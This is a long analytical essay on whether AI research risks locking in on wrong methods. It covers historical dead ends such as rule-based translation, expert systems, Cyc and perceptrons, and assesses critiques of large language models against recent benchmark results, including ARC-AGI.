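A field can settle on the wrong method even without increasing returns, because people stop collecting evidence about a method once they give up on it. The economist Michael Rothschild analysed this in 1974 with a two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. He applied the model to a shopkeeper choosing between two prices. He showed that a player who values early gains more than later ones may settle permanently on the worse lever, even when following the best possible strategy.

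Suppose researchers know that a standard method succeeds in half of all projects. A new method succeeds in either 60% or 40%, and they initially think both rates are equally likely. They try the new method and drop it when its failures outnumber its successes by a fixed margin.

| Margin at which they give up | Chance of dropping the new method if it is better | Chance that it is better, given the results so far |
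|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 23% |
| 5 | 13% | 12% |

Researchers who are more patient with a new method are less likely to abandon it wrongly, but no fixed amount of patience removes the risk. Giving up can still be reasonable, because by then the new method is probably worse than the standard one. But once researchers use only the standard method, they learn nothing more about the new one, so they never find out if they were wrong.

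A community can be less vulnerable because some of its members will have better luck than others, but in simulations published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that this depends on how they communicate. Each simulated scientist used whichever of two methods seemed better and learned from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw all the results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse method than when each scientist had only two contacts. Scientists who all see the same unlucky results may drop the better method at once, whereas when news travels slowly, some keep testing it for longer and may get results that bring the others back.

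Zollman later compared this to research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize. However, Zollman found that disagreement can also last too long. Simulated scientists who started with strong opinions and had few contacts often took a very long time to agree on the better method.

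Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of conditions in 2017. They found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, the experiments were small and the two methods were nearly equal in quality. On easier problems, full communication was about as reliable and much faster. They therefore warned against using the result to advise real scientists to communicate less.

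AI research includes both kinds of problem. Many people can cheaply test a small change to a transformer, so sharing results probably helps. But if a new approach shows its value only in very large training runs, few groups will test it, and one well-known failure could end most of the work on it. The leading companies now keep many of their results secret. This secrecy may accidentally preserve some variety, but it also leads them to repeat one another's failures.

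### Transformers and their rivals

AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have made a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and as of October 2026 he looks likely to win. However, the developers of the top models don't publish their full designs, and the two may disagree about what counts as "transformer-like". Lock-in would produce the same result, so a win for Frankle would not show that the transformer is the best design.

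Researchers can get better evidence by training different designs at the same size on the same data. The transformer's main rivals try to fix a known weakness, which is that doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of comparing its words with one another. Mamba, a design from 2023, instead reads the text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary.

In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, compared transformer and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters each. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tasks, but did worse on tasks that required copying exact details or learning from examples in the prompt. This weakness probably comes from Mamba's design, which compresses text into a summary of fixed size that can't keep every detail of a long text. A hybrid that added a few of the transformer's attention layers to Mamba beat the transformer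 on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

Several companies have since adopted hybrids. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released models that replaced three of every four attention layers with layers that need less computation. Developers will apparently abandon much of a standard design if the savings are large enough. But MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention that year. It reported that its hybrid models were worse at complex reasoning when it made them larger, and that the software for the newer methods was less mature. Only the software problem is an example of lock-in, since the reasoning problem concerns the merits of the design.

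A comparison between two designs of equal size, trained on equal data, can still be unfair if one has had more years of tuning. Around 2021, transformers began to overtake convolutional networks, an older design for recognising images. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues took a convolutional network from 2015 and trained it with newer techniques used for transformers. Its accuracy on a standard image test rose from 76.1% to 78.8% without any change to the design, which suggests that part of the transformers' apparent advantage had come from better training. After they updated the design as well, their networks matched comparable transformers.

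All these designs learn by backpropagation and run on the same chips, so researchers can try one without giving up most of their tools. An approach that needed different chips or a different way of learning would be much more expensive to test. Nobody has published a test of such an approach using anything close to the computation that companies use for a leading language model, so we don't know how it would compare at that scale.

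## Earlier AI approaches that stalled

AI researchers have abandoned leading approaches several times and sometimes returned to them. For each approach, we can ask what it achieved early on, what people inferred from those results, and what got in the way. We can also ask whether anyone at the time could have distinguished a dead end from a good idea that lacked data or computing power.

### Machine translation

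In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had picked sentences that suited it. One of the translations was "TNT is produced from coal." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machines might be translating in several important fields within five years, perhaps three.

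Ten years later the output was harder to read because programs were now translating ordinary scientific prose, not because they had got worse since 1954. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a US National Academy of Sciences committee set up to review the research, reproduces four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The committee called the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

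The main obstacle was that many words have several meanings, and a translator often needs to know about the subject to choose the right one. Bar-Hillel illustrated this in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers use their knowledge of how big boxes and writing pens are, rather than grammar, to work out that the pen is a child's playpen. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had met a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they were translating.

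US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed the field in 1966. In one test cited in its report, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could correct the output, but in the committee's own trial this took as long as translating from scratch. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. It concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect, but did not call it impossible. Victor Yngve, a machine translation researcher, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge they needed.

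Official recognition therefore came 12 years after the demonstration, about twice as long as Bar-Hillel had needed. Nelson (1967) reported in the journal *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, says the research did not stop at once. The committee wanted the government to keep paying for basic research on language, and its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. But as Hutchins (1996) notes, most of the funded research on language processing had aimed at full-scale translation, so it was hard to cut translation work without harming language research.

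Some of the work proved useful. Linguists used programs that analysed grammar and found that ordinary sentences have many more possible structures than people notice. In a West German trial, translators without a computer-made glossary of technical terms took 66% longer on average than those with one. Rules also worked well in narrow fields. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. General translation improved greatly after researchers turned to programs that learned from examples. IBM developed statistical methods in the late 1980s, and Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

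### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems did better at first because they kept to narrow subjects. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for serious infections. In a 1979 study, specialists rated treatment recommendations without knowing which came from the program. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford specialists in the comparison. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and estimated that XCON saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

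Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge rather than its method of reasoning. If he was right, more rules should produce more intelligence. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Its planners hoped these machines would converse, translate and draw on large stores of knowledge.

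But expert systems did not detect when a case was outside their field. A skin-disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Large systems were also expensive to maintain. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Each change could disrupt other rules, much as changing one part affects the others in Kauffman's landscapes.

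The Fifth Generation project cost about $400 million and built parallel computers with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs quickly. The computers didn't converse or show common sense, which suggests slow reasoning had not been the main obstacle. By 1992, ordinary computers had also improved so much that few people outside the project wanted specialised ones.

Opinion of expert systems changed unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, opens with a preface reporting "substantial agreement" that expert systems were a technological breakthrough, but controversy about their contribution to science. By then the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them had collapsed. Both judgments have held up reasonably well. Tax software and hospital systems that warn of dangerous drug combinations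 still use rules written by specialists, but hardly anyone now expects such rules to produce general intelligence.

### Forty years of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat instead blamed the trouble with expert systems on their lack of common sense. He told WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that in about 1983 he noticed almost every part of AI stalling for this reason. His own program Eurisko had won a war-game tournament two years running by designing odd but effective fleets, then stopped producing new ideas. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people leave unstated. He worked at a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to the Japanese project.

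Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of the everyday knowledge Cyc needed, such as "You have to be awake to eat." Another is that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought that once people had entered about a million such facts and rules by hand, Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 1995 his team had entered roughly that many, which took about 100 person-years. He expected Cyc to start learning from text at about that time and had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by about 2007.

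Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that after 40 years the project had amassed 30 million rules and taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls the effort impressive but says Cyc had not become a generally useful source of common sense. One reason it gives is that questions in ordinary language never quite match Cyc's precise concepts. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) adds that researchers taking this approach concentrated on what a system would need to know and neglected other things that make common sense work in people and animals.

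The published totals allow a rough test of the pump theory. Up to 1995, the team entered about 10,000 rules per person-year. Afterwards it added 29 million rules in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn for itself, this figure should have risen far more than 1.5-fold. However, a count of rules doesn't measure knowledge well. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with Gary Marcus, explains that the team used a single rule to state that any two groups in the classification of living things don't overlap unless one belongs to the other, which saved writing a separate rule for every pair.

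*Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. The critics said that if Cyc was useless, knowing this would at least let other researchers stop worrying about reinventing it.

Lenat was right that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and Wolfram (2023) agrees in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. But Lenat was wrong about where that knowledge could come from. In 1995 he used Bar-Hillel's box and pen, and similar puzzles, to argue that statistics could not resolve such ambiguities. In one puzzle, the reader must work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." By 2019 a neural network trained on large amounts of text could answer about 90% of a standard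 set of questions like this. Some researchers suspected that it used shortcuts, but models trained on text have kept improving at such questions since.

Cyc is still running. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a company that was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies, with a chain of reasoning for each choice. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes Lenat's early vision as reflected in today's knowledge graphs, databases of relationships between things, such as the one behind Google's search results. But the commercially successful ones mostly record facts about particular people, places and things, and leave out the everyday knowledge that Lenat considered essential.

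### Neural networks lose and return

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns from examples. He claimed in 1959 that it was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Perhaps a hundred groups then experimented with similar machines. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a laboratory at MIT that favoured symbolic methods, later wrote that the results were generally disappointing, because the machines did well on very simple problems but their performance deteriorated quickly on harder ones.

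Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that single-layer networks could not do certain simple tasks in any practical way, such as telling whether an image contains an odd or even number of dots. They offered only an "intuitive judgment", not a proof, that adding layers would be sterile. They called testing that judgment an important research problem, but very few people tried.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described what followed in an essay for the same issue of Daedalus, written just after neural networks had become popular again. By 1970, they wrote, only a few lonely and underfunded neural network projects remained, while the symbolic side controlled the money, graduate programmes and journals. The winners believed they had won because they were on the right track, which the brothers called a "retrospective illusion". Both approaches had solved easy problems, and both seemed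 to need explosively more computation as problems became harder. The brothers thought it had been too early to give up on either.

In their 1988 paper "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI had had its chance and failed, because common sense is a skill and may not be reducible to facts and rules. They had long criticised symbolic AI, but they were also cautious about neural networks, which they wrote might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They suspected that a network would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. LLMs have since learned many everyday generalisations from text without any of these, although critics dispute how deep this ability goes.

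Papert replied to the revival in the same issue. He admitted some hostility behind *Perceptrons* but still thought that networks scaled very badly and that the new enthusiasm rested on "toy-sized problems". He correctly described the evidence available in 1988, but he was wrong about scaling.

Neural networks were reading bank cheques by the 1990s, but many researchers moved to other learning methods that worked as well or better on the small datasets they had. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a many-layered neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its five guesses left out the right label for 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

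Most of the network's basic design dated from the 1980s, but nobody could have trained it then. Training took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, the leading supercomputer of the mid-1980s, would have needed about eight years to do that many at its top speed of 1.9 billion operations a second. Krizhevsky trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards. The contest's collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs didn't exist in the 1980s either. Some newer techniques also helped.

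### Three kinds of failure

These histories contain three kinds of failure, which are easy to confuse because funding and enthusiasm disappear in much the same way in each.

Some methods could not have worked, as Minsky and Papert proved for single-layer networks. Nobody has a similar proof about translation by handwritten rules or about Cyc, but there is strong evidence against both. Computers became many thousands of times faster after 1966, and this alone did not make rule-based translation fluent, so computing power was probably not the main thing missing. This comparison isn't quite fair, because most researchers had left and the rules received less work. Cyc is a better test in that respect, since a dedicated team worked on it for four decades. But its whole budget was roughly what a company might now spend on training one leading language model, so a defender can still say that nobody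 tried the idea on a sufficient scale.

Other methods, such as neural networks with several layers, came too early. Someone in 1975 or even 2000 could reasonably have considered them a failure.

The third kind fails as a route to general intelligence but produces methods that people still use. Search is the best example. It never led to general problem-solving, but AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks that generated candidate moves and evaluated positions. Route planners use a search method developed in 1968 for Shakey, an early mobile robot. Similarly, logic is now used in programs that check mathematical proofs, including proofs written by AI.

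A research programme can fail in more than one way. Rosenblatt's work included single-layer machines that had a proven limit and ideas about many-layered ones that were decades early. Whether neural networks were a dead end in 1970 therefore depended on which type was meant.

### What people could have known at the time

People at the time could have avoided some of these mistakes. With *Perceptrons*, they only had to read the theorem carefully. It ruled out single-layer networks, and the book openly presented its view of networks with several layers as a judgment. Nobody knew in 1969 that many-layered networks would succeed, but readers could have known that the question was open.

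ALPAC's evaluation of machine translation is an example of useful evidence. The committee's members examined translations of ordinary articles instead of selected sentences, compared how well readers performed with machine and human translations, and counted the cost of correcting mistakes. They also distinguished the claim that useful translation was not close from the claim that it was impossible, and their evidence supported only the first. They couldn't have known that the missing knowledge would eventually come from enormous collections of text, because those collections and the computers to process them did not yet exist.

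The Cyc team could have run a similar test. Their central prediction was that each new fact would make the next one easier for Cyc to learn, so they could have published how much human work each addition took and how well Cyc answered questions written by outsiders. If the work per addition had stayed nearly constant for ten years, that would have been strong evidence against the pump theory. For XCON, the corresponding figure was the number of rules people had to revise each year as the system grew.

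It is harder to say what would have shown that neural networks were an idea ahead of its time. The best evidence would have been a measurement showing that they kept improving with more data and larger computers. Researchers could run this experiment on a small scale in the late 1980s, but a good result on small problems would not have answered Papert's objection that performance would collapse on large ones. They could also have estimated when computers would be fast enough for a much bigger test, without knowing whether it would succeed. In some cases, then, people at the time could not have settled the question by thinking harder, and the sensible course was to keep some work going on a small budget.

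### How much four cases can tell us

Four cases are a very small sample, and three of them are not fully independent. Translation rules, expert systems and Cyc all relied on people writing knowledge down in symbols. If that was the mistake, these three cases are the same failure repeated, and the sample covers only two broad approaches.

The cases are also famous because they stalled, so looking only at them makes critics seem right more often than they are. Pierce, who chaired the committee on translation, attacked research on speech recognition in 1969 and compared its attractions with those of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. But in the following decades, researchers made speech recognition work with statistical methods and later with neural networks.

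AI was also a much smaller field then, and one book or committee could influence most of the funding. Many more people can now test ideas, and test them faster. But companies have invested far more in the leading approach than anyone had invested in expert systems, so we can't tell from the old cases whether today's field would change course more easily.

With those reservations, the record offers some support for both views. In line with the discovery view, several approaches produced impressive results and then stalled, some for decades, despite able researchers and confident forecasts. Later progress supports the ladder view. Computers now translate well, answer many of Lenat's common-sense puzzles and recognise objects in photographs, so the failure of one approach did not put these goals out of reach.

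In each of those cases, much of the eventual solution came from ideas that already existed when the older approach was in favour. Neural networks are older than the ALPAC report, and the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested using statistics for translation in 1949. The field recovered partly by returning to neglected ideas and adding new techniques, data and faster computers. If general intelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, these recoveries are weaker evidence that the field will achieve it.

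## Whether large language models are a wrong turn

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and François Chollet each argue, for different reasons, that large language models (LLMs) will stall as expert systems did. They deny that LLMs will become generally intelligent, though none of them doubts that a machine could be. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, even says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that machines will one day match people in every domain. Each critic identifies something LLMs lack and predicts where they will fail as a result, so we can compare the predictions with how later systems performed.

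### Errors that accumulate

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argues that every token has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance.

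The arithmetic is undisputed, but it rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step but, once off course, a 20% chance of recovering at each step. It will then be on course about 95% of the time, however long the answer is.

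Models can sometimes correct their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, including models not advertised as trained to self-correct, but all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats early mistakes as a structural weakness because a model can't change what it has already written. It proposes adding checkpoints where the model can erase a doubtful passage and try again. But a commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model can also write a correction after the mistake.

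The first assumption is doubtful too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, such as those in factual claims and logical connectives, carry much risk of error, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% error rate and the others almost none, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 have a 1% error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues built this model from other researchers' findings and have not yet fitted it to any benchmark.

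In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best model in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

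The error rate rose as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula implies. Models made more mistakes after the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect and greatly lengthened the tasks that models could complete in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

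Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's formula to argue for scaling. Under his assumptions, a model with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of completing 693. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets a model complete a task ten times longer with the same odds.

AI systems have produced many long mathematical proofs that computers have checked, even though one false step can ruin a proof. If errors accumulated without correction, such proofs should be among the hardest tasks for LLMs. Checking probably explains much of the success with proofs, because a system that learns which step failed can try another. A business plan has no such checker, and an early misjudgment can ruin every later step that depends on it. LeCun's argument is still a reason to expect trouble in long tasks without reliable feedback,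 but it doesn't show that every system that writes one token at a time must fail.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun's other main argument is that planning requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions. He calls the part that does this a world model. It takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

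He thinks text contains too little of the necessary information. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his comparison of what a chatbot has read with what a four-year-old has seen. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news article, gives the figures. An LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each has read about 60 terabytes. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes, at 2 megabytes a second. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information, because most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn how the physical world works without this visual data.

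LeCun adds that the LLM's method of learning suits words better than video. A model can assign a probability to every word that might come next, because the vocabulary is finite, but it can't do this for every possible video frame. Most details of a frame are also unpredictable. He wants systems to predict a simplified description of each frame instead, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

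Defenders reply that predicting text well requires some understanding of what the text describes. Sutskever's example is a detective novel cut off just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word, a model has to work out who did it.

Experiments support both sides. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and its accuracy fell sharply when they forced detours. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce a world model, but good predictions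 don't guarantee that world model is accurate.

The best recent evidence against LeCun comes from GPT-6 Astra's attempts at unfamiliar computer games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra worked out each game's rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that simulated moving guards and compared its predictions with what happened. These programs fit LeCun's definition of a world model.

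LeCun can answer that such games are closer to computer code than to a kitchen. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he accepts that LLMs work in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields consists largely of manipulating symbols. At a conference in July 2026, he called LLMs "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video, and pointed out that nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). In a September lecture, after Astra's release, he again said that LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

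He exempts mathematics and coding, so his argument is narrower than the formula on his slide, which applied to any long answer. He also runs a company developing the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute, as do the companies selling LLMs.

### Learning from experience

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate people instead of learning from the world. They predict what a person would say, whereas an animal predicts what will happen and is surprised when its prediction is wrong. Sutton considers a goal essential to intelligence, because without one there is no right or wrong action to learn from. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake LLMs.

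This may seem odd, because supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In it, he argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks LLMs do some of both, since they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on text that people have written.

The record since 2024 partly supports Sutton. When a model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, the model has a goal and learns from the result. Some of the largest recent gains came from this kind of training. But Sutton also doubted that an LLM was a good starting point for learning from experience, and the evidence so far is against him on that. A network with random parameters would almost never solve a hard problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Training on text first lets it succeed sometimes.

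His criticism applies better to LLMs after release. A person who does a job for six months gets better at it, while an LLM's parameters normally stay the same until its developer retrains it. The model can still learn within a task by keeping notes, as Astra did. Notes work well for a rule that can be put into words, such as "the blue switch opens the door". It is less clear that they can replace practice for a skill that is hard to explain, such as judging which customers are about to leave.

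### Outside the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it output 1110. The network had learned that the last digit is always 0, instead of the rule a person would have learned, "copy the input".

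He predicts that LLMs will do well near their training data and become unreliable further away, and that more data will widen the range where they work but won't make them reliable outside it. LeCun similarly says in his conversation with Manyika that developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be rare ones it hasn't seen, and a system that seemed brilliant can look stupid on those.

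In June 2025 Marcus drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study in which reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. This looked like the failure he had predicted. Sinha and colleagues dispute that interpretation, because the models had followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong. They attribute the failures to mistakes in carrying out the plan, which become more likely as the puzzle gets longer.

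A better test uses unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but that game used common mechanics. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Marcus would expect this result, though a single game is weak evidence.

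Researchers are also trying to remove this weakness. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a transformer that repeats the same computation many times. The researchers randomly corrupted its internal state during training, so it had to learn to detect and repair errors that would otherwise ruin its answers to problems larger than those in its training data.

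Marcus's prediction is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Critics and defenders would need to agree beforehand on which tasks count as new.

### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn

Chollet's ARC benchmarks are his attempt to define new tasks in advance. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. He predicted that models which mainly store and retrieve patterns would fail at simple tasks they had never seen, even if they became much larger.

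Each task in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For five years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far larger GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computation.

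ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0%. By July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and Alberto reports more than 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small computer games that have no instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that the system solved 63% of the games.

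People had solved all 135 games, but the best model at the March 2026 release scored 0.50%, by ARC Prize's revised figures. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. These model scores all come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

The results support Chollet's claim that making text predictors larger was not enough, but not the stronger claim that systems built on LLMs can't learn new tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, had also expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the models solved. But in ARC Prize's other test setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

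Scores on each new version of ARC-AGI started very low, which suggests that success on the previous version had not carried over well. But o3 came five years after ARC-AGI-1, while scores passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about 16 months and 60% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Models may have become better at learning, or companies may have become quicker at training them for a new format. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games without seeing the test.

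### Two harnesses, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores come from different test setups. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

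Memory makes a large difference, as OpenAI had found with its previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
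|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Astra at high reasoning effort, unpublished games | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Astra with reasoning effort set to none, unpublished games | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% therefore mixes the model's improvement with the effect of better memory. On the same standard harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the second harness, since a person playing a game doesn't have to forget each thought after acting on it. Chollet largely accepts this. In a July 2026 statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark are not. An experiment with Duke University shows why he objects to them. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness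 was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model can score well below 100% and still play as well as most people. But people are much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, while Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098. Even if that run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost more than $190 per game.

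ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only part of this, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect.

### Improved or replaced

The systems that did well on these tests differ from the LLMs the critics first described. They learn from rewards as well as text, reason at length before answering, and often run programs or search for information. Whether they count as a success for LLMs or a replacement for them again depends on how broadly we define the LLM approach.

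All four critics can claim to have been partly right. Chollet said in December 2024 that nobody could have matched o3's score by giving GPT-4 more computation. Marcus argued in July 2025 that models that run code had vindicated his proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Sutton can point to the use of reinforcement learning. LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and he considers this a primitive form of the search he thinks intelligence needs.

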